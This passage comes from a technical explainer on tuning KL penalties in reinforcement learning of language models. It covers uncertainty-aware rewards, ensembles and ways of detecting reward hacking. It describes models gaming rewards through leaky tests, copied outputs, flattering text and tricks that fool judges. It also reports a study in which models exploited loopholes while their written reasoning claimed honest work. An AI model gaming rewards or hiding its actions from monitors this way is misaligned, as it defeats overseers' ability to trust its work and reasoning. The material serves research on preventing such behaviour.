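If the two methods earn exactly the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the original 2-to-1 ratio for any positive β. When β is tiny, though, even a small difference in reward can change the ratio greatly. If factoring earns 1 and the formula earns 0.99, perhaps because of a small penalty on length, a β of 0.05 multiplies the ratio by only 1.2, while a β of 0.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. The tiny KL penalties common in maths training therefore don't reliably protect variety at the optimum, although they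 can slow its loss during training, as NVIDIA found with a β of 0.0001.

### Stability in long tool-using runs

Developers who train agents to use tools have started to limit drift again, but Lambert explains that they now mostly try to keep the policy close to the model that generated the training samples rather than the reference. That model may be several updates old, because an agent's attempt can run to more than 20 turns and training often continues in the meantime. The software that generates text also calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. These mismatches can destabilize a run even when every reward is correct.

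Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. Instability grew when attempts exceeded 10 turns and didn't appear below 5. A small KL penalty towards the reference model made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models trained for agent tasks, were also trained without this penalty.

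One newer method ignores tokens whose probability differs too much between the sampling policy and the policy in training. It uses the absolute difference, whereas PPO's clipping uses the ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10 but the difference is only 0.0009, so the method still uses the token. A rise from 0.5 to 0.65 has a ratio of only 1.3, but the difference is 0.15, a much larger change in behaviour.

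A penalty towards the original model can still help when samples are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with samples up to ten updates old, and the penalty stabilized training that was unstable without it, as it had in their runs on a number puzzle. The right β for such a run depends on the delay as well as the verifier, and reducing the delay may be a better remedy.

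### A cost to the faithfulness of written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a KL penalty can make this text less trustworthy. Its June 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, *Preliminary investigation* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes training runs on coding problems that the models could almost never solve honestly. The researchers planted three loopholes in the test environment, told the models about them and asked the models not to use them.

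The models learned to use the loopholes with or without a penalty. Without one, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model described what it was doing in its reasoning. With β at 0.02, it more often described an honest attempt while submitting code that exploited a loophole, and this happened with all three seeds. In a Qwen model of the same size, tested with one seed, the rate of this mismatch was about 70% without a penalty and nearly 100% with it.

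UK AISI's tentative explanation is that the reward depended only on the submitted code, so once a model could use a loophole without first writing about it, its reasoning no longer affected the reward, while the penalty still pulled that reasoning towards the reference model's ordinary problem-solving. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch. Rewarding faithful reasoning directly nearly eliminated it, but a model might learn to satisfy the judge that measures faithfulness without reasoning faithfully. On separate tests, the models with faithful reasoning also showed misaligned behaviour at about three times the rate of the others.

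The setup was narrow because the same three loopholes worked on every problem, which made them easy to memorize. A loophole that takes more thought to exploit might still leave traces in the reasoning. UK AISI doesn't know whether leading developers use such a penalty, and notes that the penalty can help keep reasoning readable. But in these runs it failed to prevent the cheating and removed a warning sign. A developer who relies on a penalty to allow time for audits should therefore check the submitted work as well as the reasoning.

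### Separating the two parts of the coefficient

Only part of the penalty coefficient β depends on how reliable the reward is. A developer can estimate the rest by training on prompts with trustworthy rewards and testing the skills and refusals that the model should keep. Suppose a run drifts by 5 nats and scores on those tests fall by 1 percentage point. If the developer values a point on those tests as much as a point on the new task, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each nat of drift is equivalent to losing 0.002 of reward, so β for a perfect verifier is 0.002.

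By the earlier formulas, random flips with J = 0.5 would halve this figure to 0.001, and persistent Gaussian error with R = 0.5 would double it to 0.004. Separately, a penalty protects against errors that the policy can exploit, which is a reason to use one even if drift itself does no harm.

The estimate will be rough, because forgetting depends on the task and doesn't rise steadily with KL. In the short single-task runs by Chen and colleagues, the part of β that doesn't depend on the reward's reliability was usually close to zero. It may be larger in long runs or when a model learns several tasks in turn, but in those cases a penalty on the old tasks' prompts is likely to prevent more forgetting, for the same loss of learning, than a larger β on the new tasks.

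## Adjusting the penalty during a training run

A single β penalizes drift equally whether the reward model is scoring a familiar kind of response or one unlike anything in its training data. Trainers can instead lower the score, or shrink the update, wherever the reward looks unreliable. They can also give each kind of task its own limit on drift and change it as they gather evidence.

### Deducting for uncertainty

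Most reward models output a single score, which carries no information about its own precision. Suppose the model instead gives a probability distribution for the true reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score by imagining an adversary. The adversary may replace the distribution with a less favourable one, Q, but pays β for every nat by which Q differs from the original:

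cautious score = minimum over Q of [ average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ original) ]

If the original is Gaussian, the adversary does best by shifting it down by some amount s without changing its shape. The shift has a KL divergence of s²/(2σ²), so the total is

μ − s + β × s²/(2σ²)

This is lowest at s = σ²/β, where it equals

cautious score = μ − σ²/(2β)

For other distributions, the answer is −β × ln(average of exp(−reward/β)).

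In the example with responses A, B and C, the judging model scored the correct answer A at 1 and the overrated answer C at 2. Suppose its scores for A and B have a standard deviation of 0.2, and its score for C, an unfamiliar kind of answer, has one of 1.5. The deduction then reverses the ranking of A and C at any β below about 1.1:

| β | Cautious score, A | Cautious score, C | True reward with ordinary scores | True reward with cautious scores |
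|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

With cautious scores, loosening the penalty helps instead of hurting, but only because the model gives C a standard deviation of 1.5. If it gave C 0.2, like the other two, all three deductions would be equal and the policy would not change.

The deduction also shrinks as β grows, because β sets the penalty on the adversary as well as on the policy. A trainer who raises β because the reward model is unreliable would therefore weaken the deduction, which is the other safeguard. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both penalties, but they note that the two need not match. It is safer to give the adversary a separate coefficient, α, and subtract σ²/(2α).

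Bayesian reasoning alone does not require the deduction. Under the Bayesian reading of the penalty, averaging over the same uncertainty gives μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertain responses. A trainer who wanted only the highest expected true reward would use μ itself, provided that μ was right on average. The reason to be cautious is that μ is probably too high on average for the responses that training finds, because training favours overestimated responses and large overestimates are more likely where the model is uncertain.

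Hahami and colleagues report no training runs. The best evidence for a deduction from the reward comes from a related method in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Their reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, both learned from ordinary preference pairs. They measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses, average the overlaps, and subtract 10 times the average rather than the variance.

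The policies were 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with PPO, and GPT-4o-mini compared their answers with GPT-4o's. The untrained policy won 14.6% of comparisons. The table shows when each policy's win rate peaked and how high it got.

| Reward | Step at peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, average score | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
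| Five models, average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The overlap penalty produced a later, higher peak. Subtracting the standard deviation instead worked less well, and raising the weight from 10 to 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. The results don't include a measure of variation between seeds, so the gaps of one or two points among the other methods mean little.

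A weakness of the overlap measure is that it treats a response with an enormous score as *certain*, because two distributions overlap very little when their means are far apart. If the model scored C at 20 with the same standard deviation of 1.5, C's overlap with A would be practically zero and the deduction would not apply to C. The method compares each response with a long list of earlier ones, so the overlap would rise only after the policy had written many responses like C.

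### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An older way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the models' scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases of the cautious score. The average corresponds to a very large β, the lowest score corresponds to a β near zero, and the variance rule is the Gaussian formula with a freely chosen coefficient.

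The Gaussian formula can lower a score too far. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1, for an average of 1.4. At β = 1, the exact cautious score is 0.43 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.60, which is fairly close. At β = 0.25, the exact score is −0.60, but the Gaussian formula gives −1.80, which is below all ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because these contain too little information about the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

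Ensembles fail when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues made this point in *Helping or Herding?* (2024), where ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Suppose three reward models score C, the wrong answer, at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and A at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. C leads by 1.0 on average. Using each answer's lowest score widens the lead to 1.2, and subtracting the variance from each average also widens it, because the models agree more closely on C than on A. Models trained on the same comparisons and from the same starting weights are likely to share such errors.

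Ensembles have performed poorly in later comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested the variance rule with three reward models against Dr. GRPO with one. They also tested their own method, which gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a stronger model.

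| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| One reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Sign-based weighting | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On general instructions, the ensemble prevented the damage done by a single reward model, but the policy learned almost nothing. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single model, including in two larger settings left out of the table. The ensemble's members were smaller, to keep the total size comparable. That may explain some of the gap, though larger members did not help the Pythia policy.

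Sign-based weighting needs only one reward model. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, so a response's advantage depends on how its features differ from the group's average. Ono and colleagues calculate Δ, the size of the smallest change to the weights that would flip the advantage's sign. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε at 0.1, a response with Δ = 0.4 keeps three-quarters of its advantage, while one with Δ = 0.05 has its advantage reversed.

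The method still needed a sufficiently strong KL penalty. With β at 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or without the weighting, but at 0.005 or 0.01 the weighting improved the result. Ono and colleagues used the stronger model's judgments to choose every method's settings, so a trainer without such a judge should expect a smaller improvement.

Errors in the *size* of a score are a separate problem, because one inflated score changes every other advantage in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scored 8, and a long one full of buzzwords scored 20. The long answer raised the group's mean to 9, so the useful answer received an advantage of −0.15 and the long one received +1.66.

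One way to account for unreliable rewards is to use a reward model that predicts a range for each score. The width of the ranges is set on held-out data so that a chosen share of the known rewards falls inside them, and responses with wide ranges then have less influence on the update. The coverage guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones. They gradually stop doing so as training changes the policy, so the ranges need recalibrating on the current policy's responses.

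### Penalizing steep rewards instead of distance

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues let the policy move freely but discourage it from settling where the reward changes sharply. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters from the training objective. They reason that true quality should change gradually between similar responses, so a score that jumps between near-identical responses is probably wrong. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which does not hold for text, so the evidence for the method is mainly empirical.

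| Reward and policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, 3B (win rate) | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths matcher, 0.5B (accuracy) | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths matcher, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judging model on maths, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judging model on maths, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The four maths rows are also unusually good evidence about the KL penalty, because the policies and problems are the same and only the source of the reward changes. With the matcher, the penalty did nothing for one policy and lowered the other's score by 8 points. With a small judging model, which the policy learned to fool with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, the larger policy scored 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. This is what we'd expect if a less reliable reward needs a tighter limit. However, the comparison covers only one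 matcher and one judge, and only the smaller policy was run with several seeds.

A rising gradient norm is also a useful warning sign, since the norm rose as the policy began to fool the judge. But a steady norm doesn't rule out reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward can be wrong over a broad, flat region, where their penalty could encourage hacking without the gradient norm rising.

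### Varying β by prompt, domain or token

Several methods vary the penalty within a run, but most respond to something other than the reliability of the reward. *expo* (2026), for example, lowers β when the policy fails most of a batch, on the grounds that the reference model is a poor guide there, and raises it when the policy succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does roughly the opposite. It applies a KL penalty only to prompts the base model rarely solves, to preserve that model's few correct solutions.

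The second approach better matches the penalty to the reliability of the reward. On prompts with a 1% success rate, most of the responses that even a good verifier accepts can be wrong, so loosening the limit there gives the policy the most freedom where the reward is least reliable. To find those prompts, the method checks whether any of eight responses from the base model succeeds. Eight is too few to be reliable, because a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time will produce at least one success in eight responses only 34% of the time.

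Other methods base the adjustment on the reward or the model's own confidence. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trained a model to locate items on a screen, multiplies β by the reward divided by its maximum. This scored 1.8 points higher than the best fixed β. *RESTRAIN* (2025) makes smaller updates on prompts where the model's answers disagree with one another. This fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, just as an ensemble fails when its members share an error.

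Token-level methods for preference training also adjust the penalty in different directions. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applies a stricter penalty to important tokens because they dominate the implied reward and are therefore the most open to hacking. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses a smaller β for tokens that deserve more credit, which gives them more room to change.

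*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to matching the penalty to the reward's reliability. It rewards a student model for copying the changes that training made to a teacher. The best fixed β differed between teacher–student pairs, and a larger reward did not necessarily mean better results. An adaptive penalty kept the student where the comparison with the teacher remained informative. None of these methods sets β for each domain from audited error rates, so a trainer who wants to do that has to combine parts of existing methods.

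### Starting limits for a mixed run

As an example, one run trains a single policy on three kinds of prompt: maths problems scored by an answer matcher, coding problems whose tests are known to leak, and general requests scored by a preference model. The limits below are reasonable starting points for a sweep, but they haven't been shown to be optimal. They apply when a correct answer earns 1, preference scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses, and the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

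| Reward | Starting limit | Work to do before training |
|---|---|---|
| Maths matcher | β of 0 or 0.001 | Fix wrongful rejections caused by formatting |
| Leaky code tests | The same | Sample 16 programs per problem and flag those whose passing programs fail better tests |
| Preference model | Half the best budget from a pilot run, with a controller adjusting β | Collect comparisons of recent responses, and train several models or one that estimates uncertainty |

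The split between the first and last rows follows the common practice described in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026). The code tests are less reliable than the matcher, but their β is no larger because repairing or removing tests deals with their errors more directly. The preference prompts can be left until late in the run, as in *DeepSeek-R1*.

The program should multiply each prompt's KL by its domain's β and log the KL separately for each domain, including domains whose prompts are paused.

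### An independent score on a fixed sample

The trainer also needs a score that never feeds into the reward. One way to get one is to set aside 500 prompts from each domain and have every checkpoint answer them. A stronger equivalence checker, with human spot checks, can grade the maths answers, a much larger hidden test suite can check the programs, and people can compare the general responses with the starting model's. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) did something similar, averaging the verdicts of three strong judging models on medical, legal and financial tasks. It kept these tasks separate from those used to measure agreement between judges.

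Using the same prompts each time makes small changes easier to detect. At an accuracy of 60%, a single score on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points. If only 8% of the problems change between right and wrong between checkpoints, the standard error of the change in score is about 1.3 points. A trainer who picks checkpoints by this score will gradually overfit to it, so a second sample should stay unused until the end.

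The checks should be frequent, because little hacking in a pilot run does not guarantee the same in later runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking takes over, and that the onset varies substantially even between repeated runs. Using a simulator that learns from a handful of smaller runs, they also found ways to order the same training tasks so that training lasted 96.6% longer before hacking set in.

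### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

| Sign | What to check | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises, independent score stalls | The highest-scoring recent responses | Repair the verifier if they share a fault, tighten if they don't |
| KL rises, accuracy doesn't | Response length, variety and the KL estimator | Tighten, or stop training that domain |
| Reward gains come mostly from tasks known to leak | Passing responses on those tasks | Repair the tests, or drop the tasks |
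| Independent score falls | Earlier checkpoints | Return to the last good one, then fix the cause |

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking once exploits outnumber correct responses or accuracy falls below half the base model's. That definition is useful for comparing finished runs, but it detects hacking far too late to serve as a warning during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more sensitive test, which alters some of the policy's responses and scores them again. If changing the formatting moves the score more than damaging the content does, recent gains are suspect.

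*Tightening* the penalty suits errors that are still rare and have no single cause. It works poorly when the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, and a KL penalty delayed the resulting collapse without preventing it. Tightening can also reduce accuracy, and did so substantially in *PrAg-PO*'s (2026) maths training, where raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse.

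*Repair* is better than a KL penalty when many bad responses share a fault. In an experiment in *IR³* (2026), a KL penalty cut the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 1.42, while suppressing the particular features that the policy exploited cut it to 0.41. The order of repairs matters too, because training can suppress some errors without a repair. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. When the accepted error was different for every problem, errors fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5% during training. When all 64 problems shared the same error, it ended at 16% of accepted answers on average. Training on problems where the verifier accepts an error reinforces it on other problems through the shared weights, while training on problems where the verifier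 rejects it makes it less likely.

Repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies that differed by up to 38 points, so Li and colleagues advise first fixing the mistakes that the model repeats across prompts. The model was very small, and whether errors grew or shrank overall also depended on the learning rate, but the advice is easy to follow.

Dropping tasks makes sense when the faults are concentrated in a few tasks and have no common cause, because each fault would need its own repair. Returning to a checkpoint is necessary once the policy has learned a bad habit well. Egashira and colleagues found that a learned trigger usually survived even frequent use of a perfect checker. *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports acting early, since penalizing detected hacks during training let the true reward recover, but removing hacked examples from the imitation data beforehand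 kept hacking near zero for the whole run.

### First decision: code rewards rise but accuracy doesn't

All the numbers in this example and the next are invented. The run has 1,000 coding problems, of which the audit before training flagged 200 as leaky. The trainer compares steps 200 and 400:

| | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, accepted by the matcher | 52% | 58% |
| Maths, independent accuracy | 55% | 61% |
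| Code, passing the training tests | 48% | 60% |
| – on the 200 flagged problems | 40% | 96% |
| – on the other 800 | 50% | 51% |
| Code, independent accuracy | 41% | 41% |

Training on maths is going well, since both scores rose by 6 points. The matcher still rejects some correct answers, but that is no reason to change β. In code, the flagged problems account for 11.2 of the 12 points gained. The trainer reads 100 passing programs from those problems and finds that 70 copy the expected outputs from a test file.

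A tighter limit would not help much. On the flagged problems, the reference model used this trick 5% of the time and solved the problem honestly 10% of the time. Always solving it honestly takes at least 2.3 nats, but a budget of 2.5 nats would also let the policy use the trick in about 92% of its responses. The trainer therefore leaves β unchanged and moves the test file to where the program can't access it, which closes the loophole on every problem at once.

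A second audit shows that the tests for 40 of the 200 problems still accept wrong programs, for unrelated reasons. The trainer drops these problems instead of writing new tests for them, because they make up only 4% of the coding set and new tests often reject correct programs.

The policy still uses the trick. On a problem where 95% of its responses use it, two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no attempt without the trick. After the repair, every response in those groups would fail, and the policy would learn nothing from them. In saved checkpoints, the trick appears in 2% of passing programs at step 200, 4% at step 250 and 19% at step 300, so the trainer restarts from step 250. This also discards 150 steps of good maths training, which is a drawback of sharing one policy and a reason to check more often than every 200 steps.

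### Second decision: people stop preferring the responses

Later in the run, the trainer adds the preference prompts. The pilot run suggested that the best KL budget was about 8 nats, so the controller starts with a target of 4 nats. Early results look good, so the trainer lets the target rise. Five reward models score each response, and people compare the trained model's responses to 500 fixed prompts with the starting model's.

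| KL on preference prompts, nats | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy score | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Typical standard deviation among the five models | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Human win rate | 59% | 65% | 64% | 59% |

The proxy score is still rising at 8 nats of KL, but the win rate is 6 points lower than it was at 4 nats. If the verdict changed on a fifth of the prompts, the standard error of the drop in win rate is about 2 points, so the drop is probably real. The independent maths and code scores are steady, which suggests the problem is the preference reward rather than general damage to the model.

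This time the highest-scoring responses share no single trick, but they are somewhat longer and more flattering, and the reward models' scores for them differ more. A tighter limit suits errors of this kind, so the trainer returns to the checkpoint at 4 nats and sets the controller's target to 4 nats. The proxy score has grown roughly as 0.6 times the square root of the KL, so holding the policy at 4 nats instead of 8 requires a β of about 0.15 instead of 0.11. The coefficients for maths and code do not change.

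The trainer also starts subtracting σ²/(2α) from each score. With α at 0.25, the deduction is 0.18 when the standard deviation σ is 0.3 and 0.72 when it is 0.6. Moving from 4 to 8 nats would now raise the average score only from 1.02 to 1.08 instead of from 1.2 to 1.8, which removes most of the incentive to drift further.

If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.3 while the win rate fell, the five reward models would have been making the same mistake, and the deduction would have taken the same 0.18 from good and bad responses. The trainer would then need new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses to retrain the reward models, and should hold the policy at 4 nats until the retrained models were ready.
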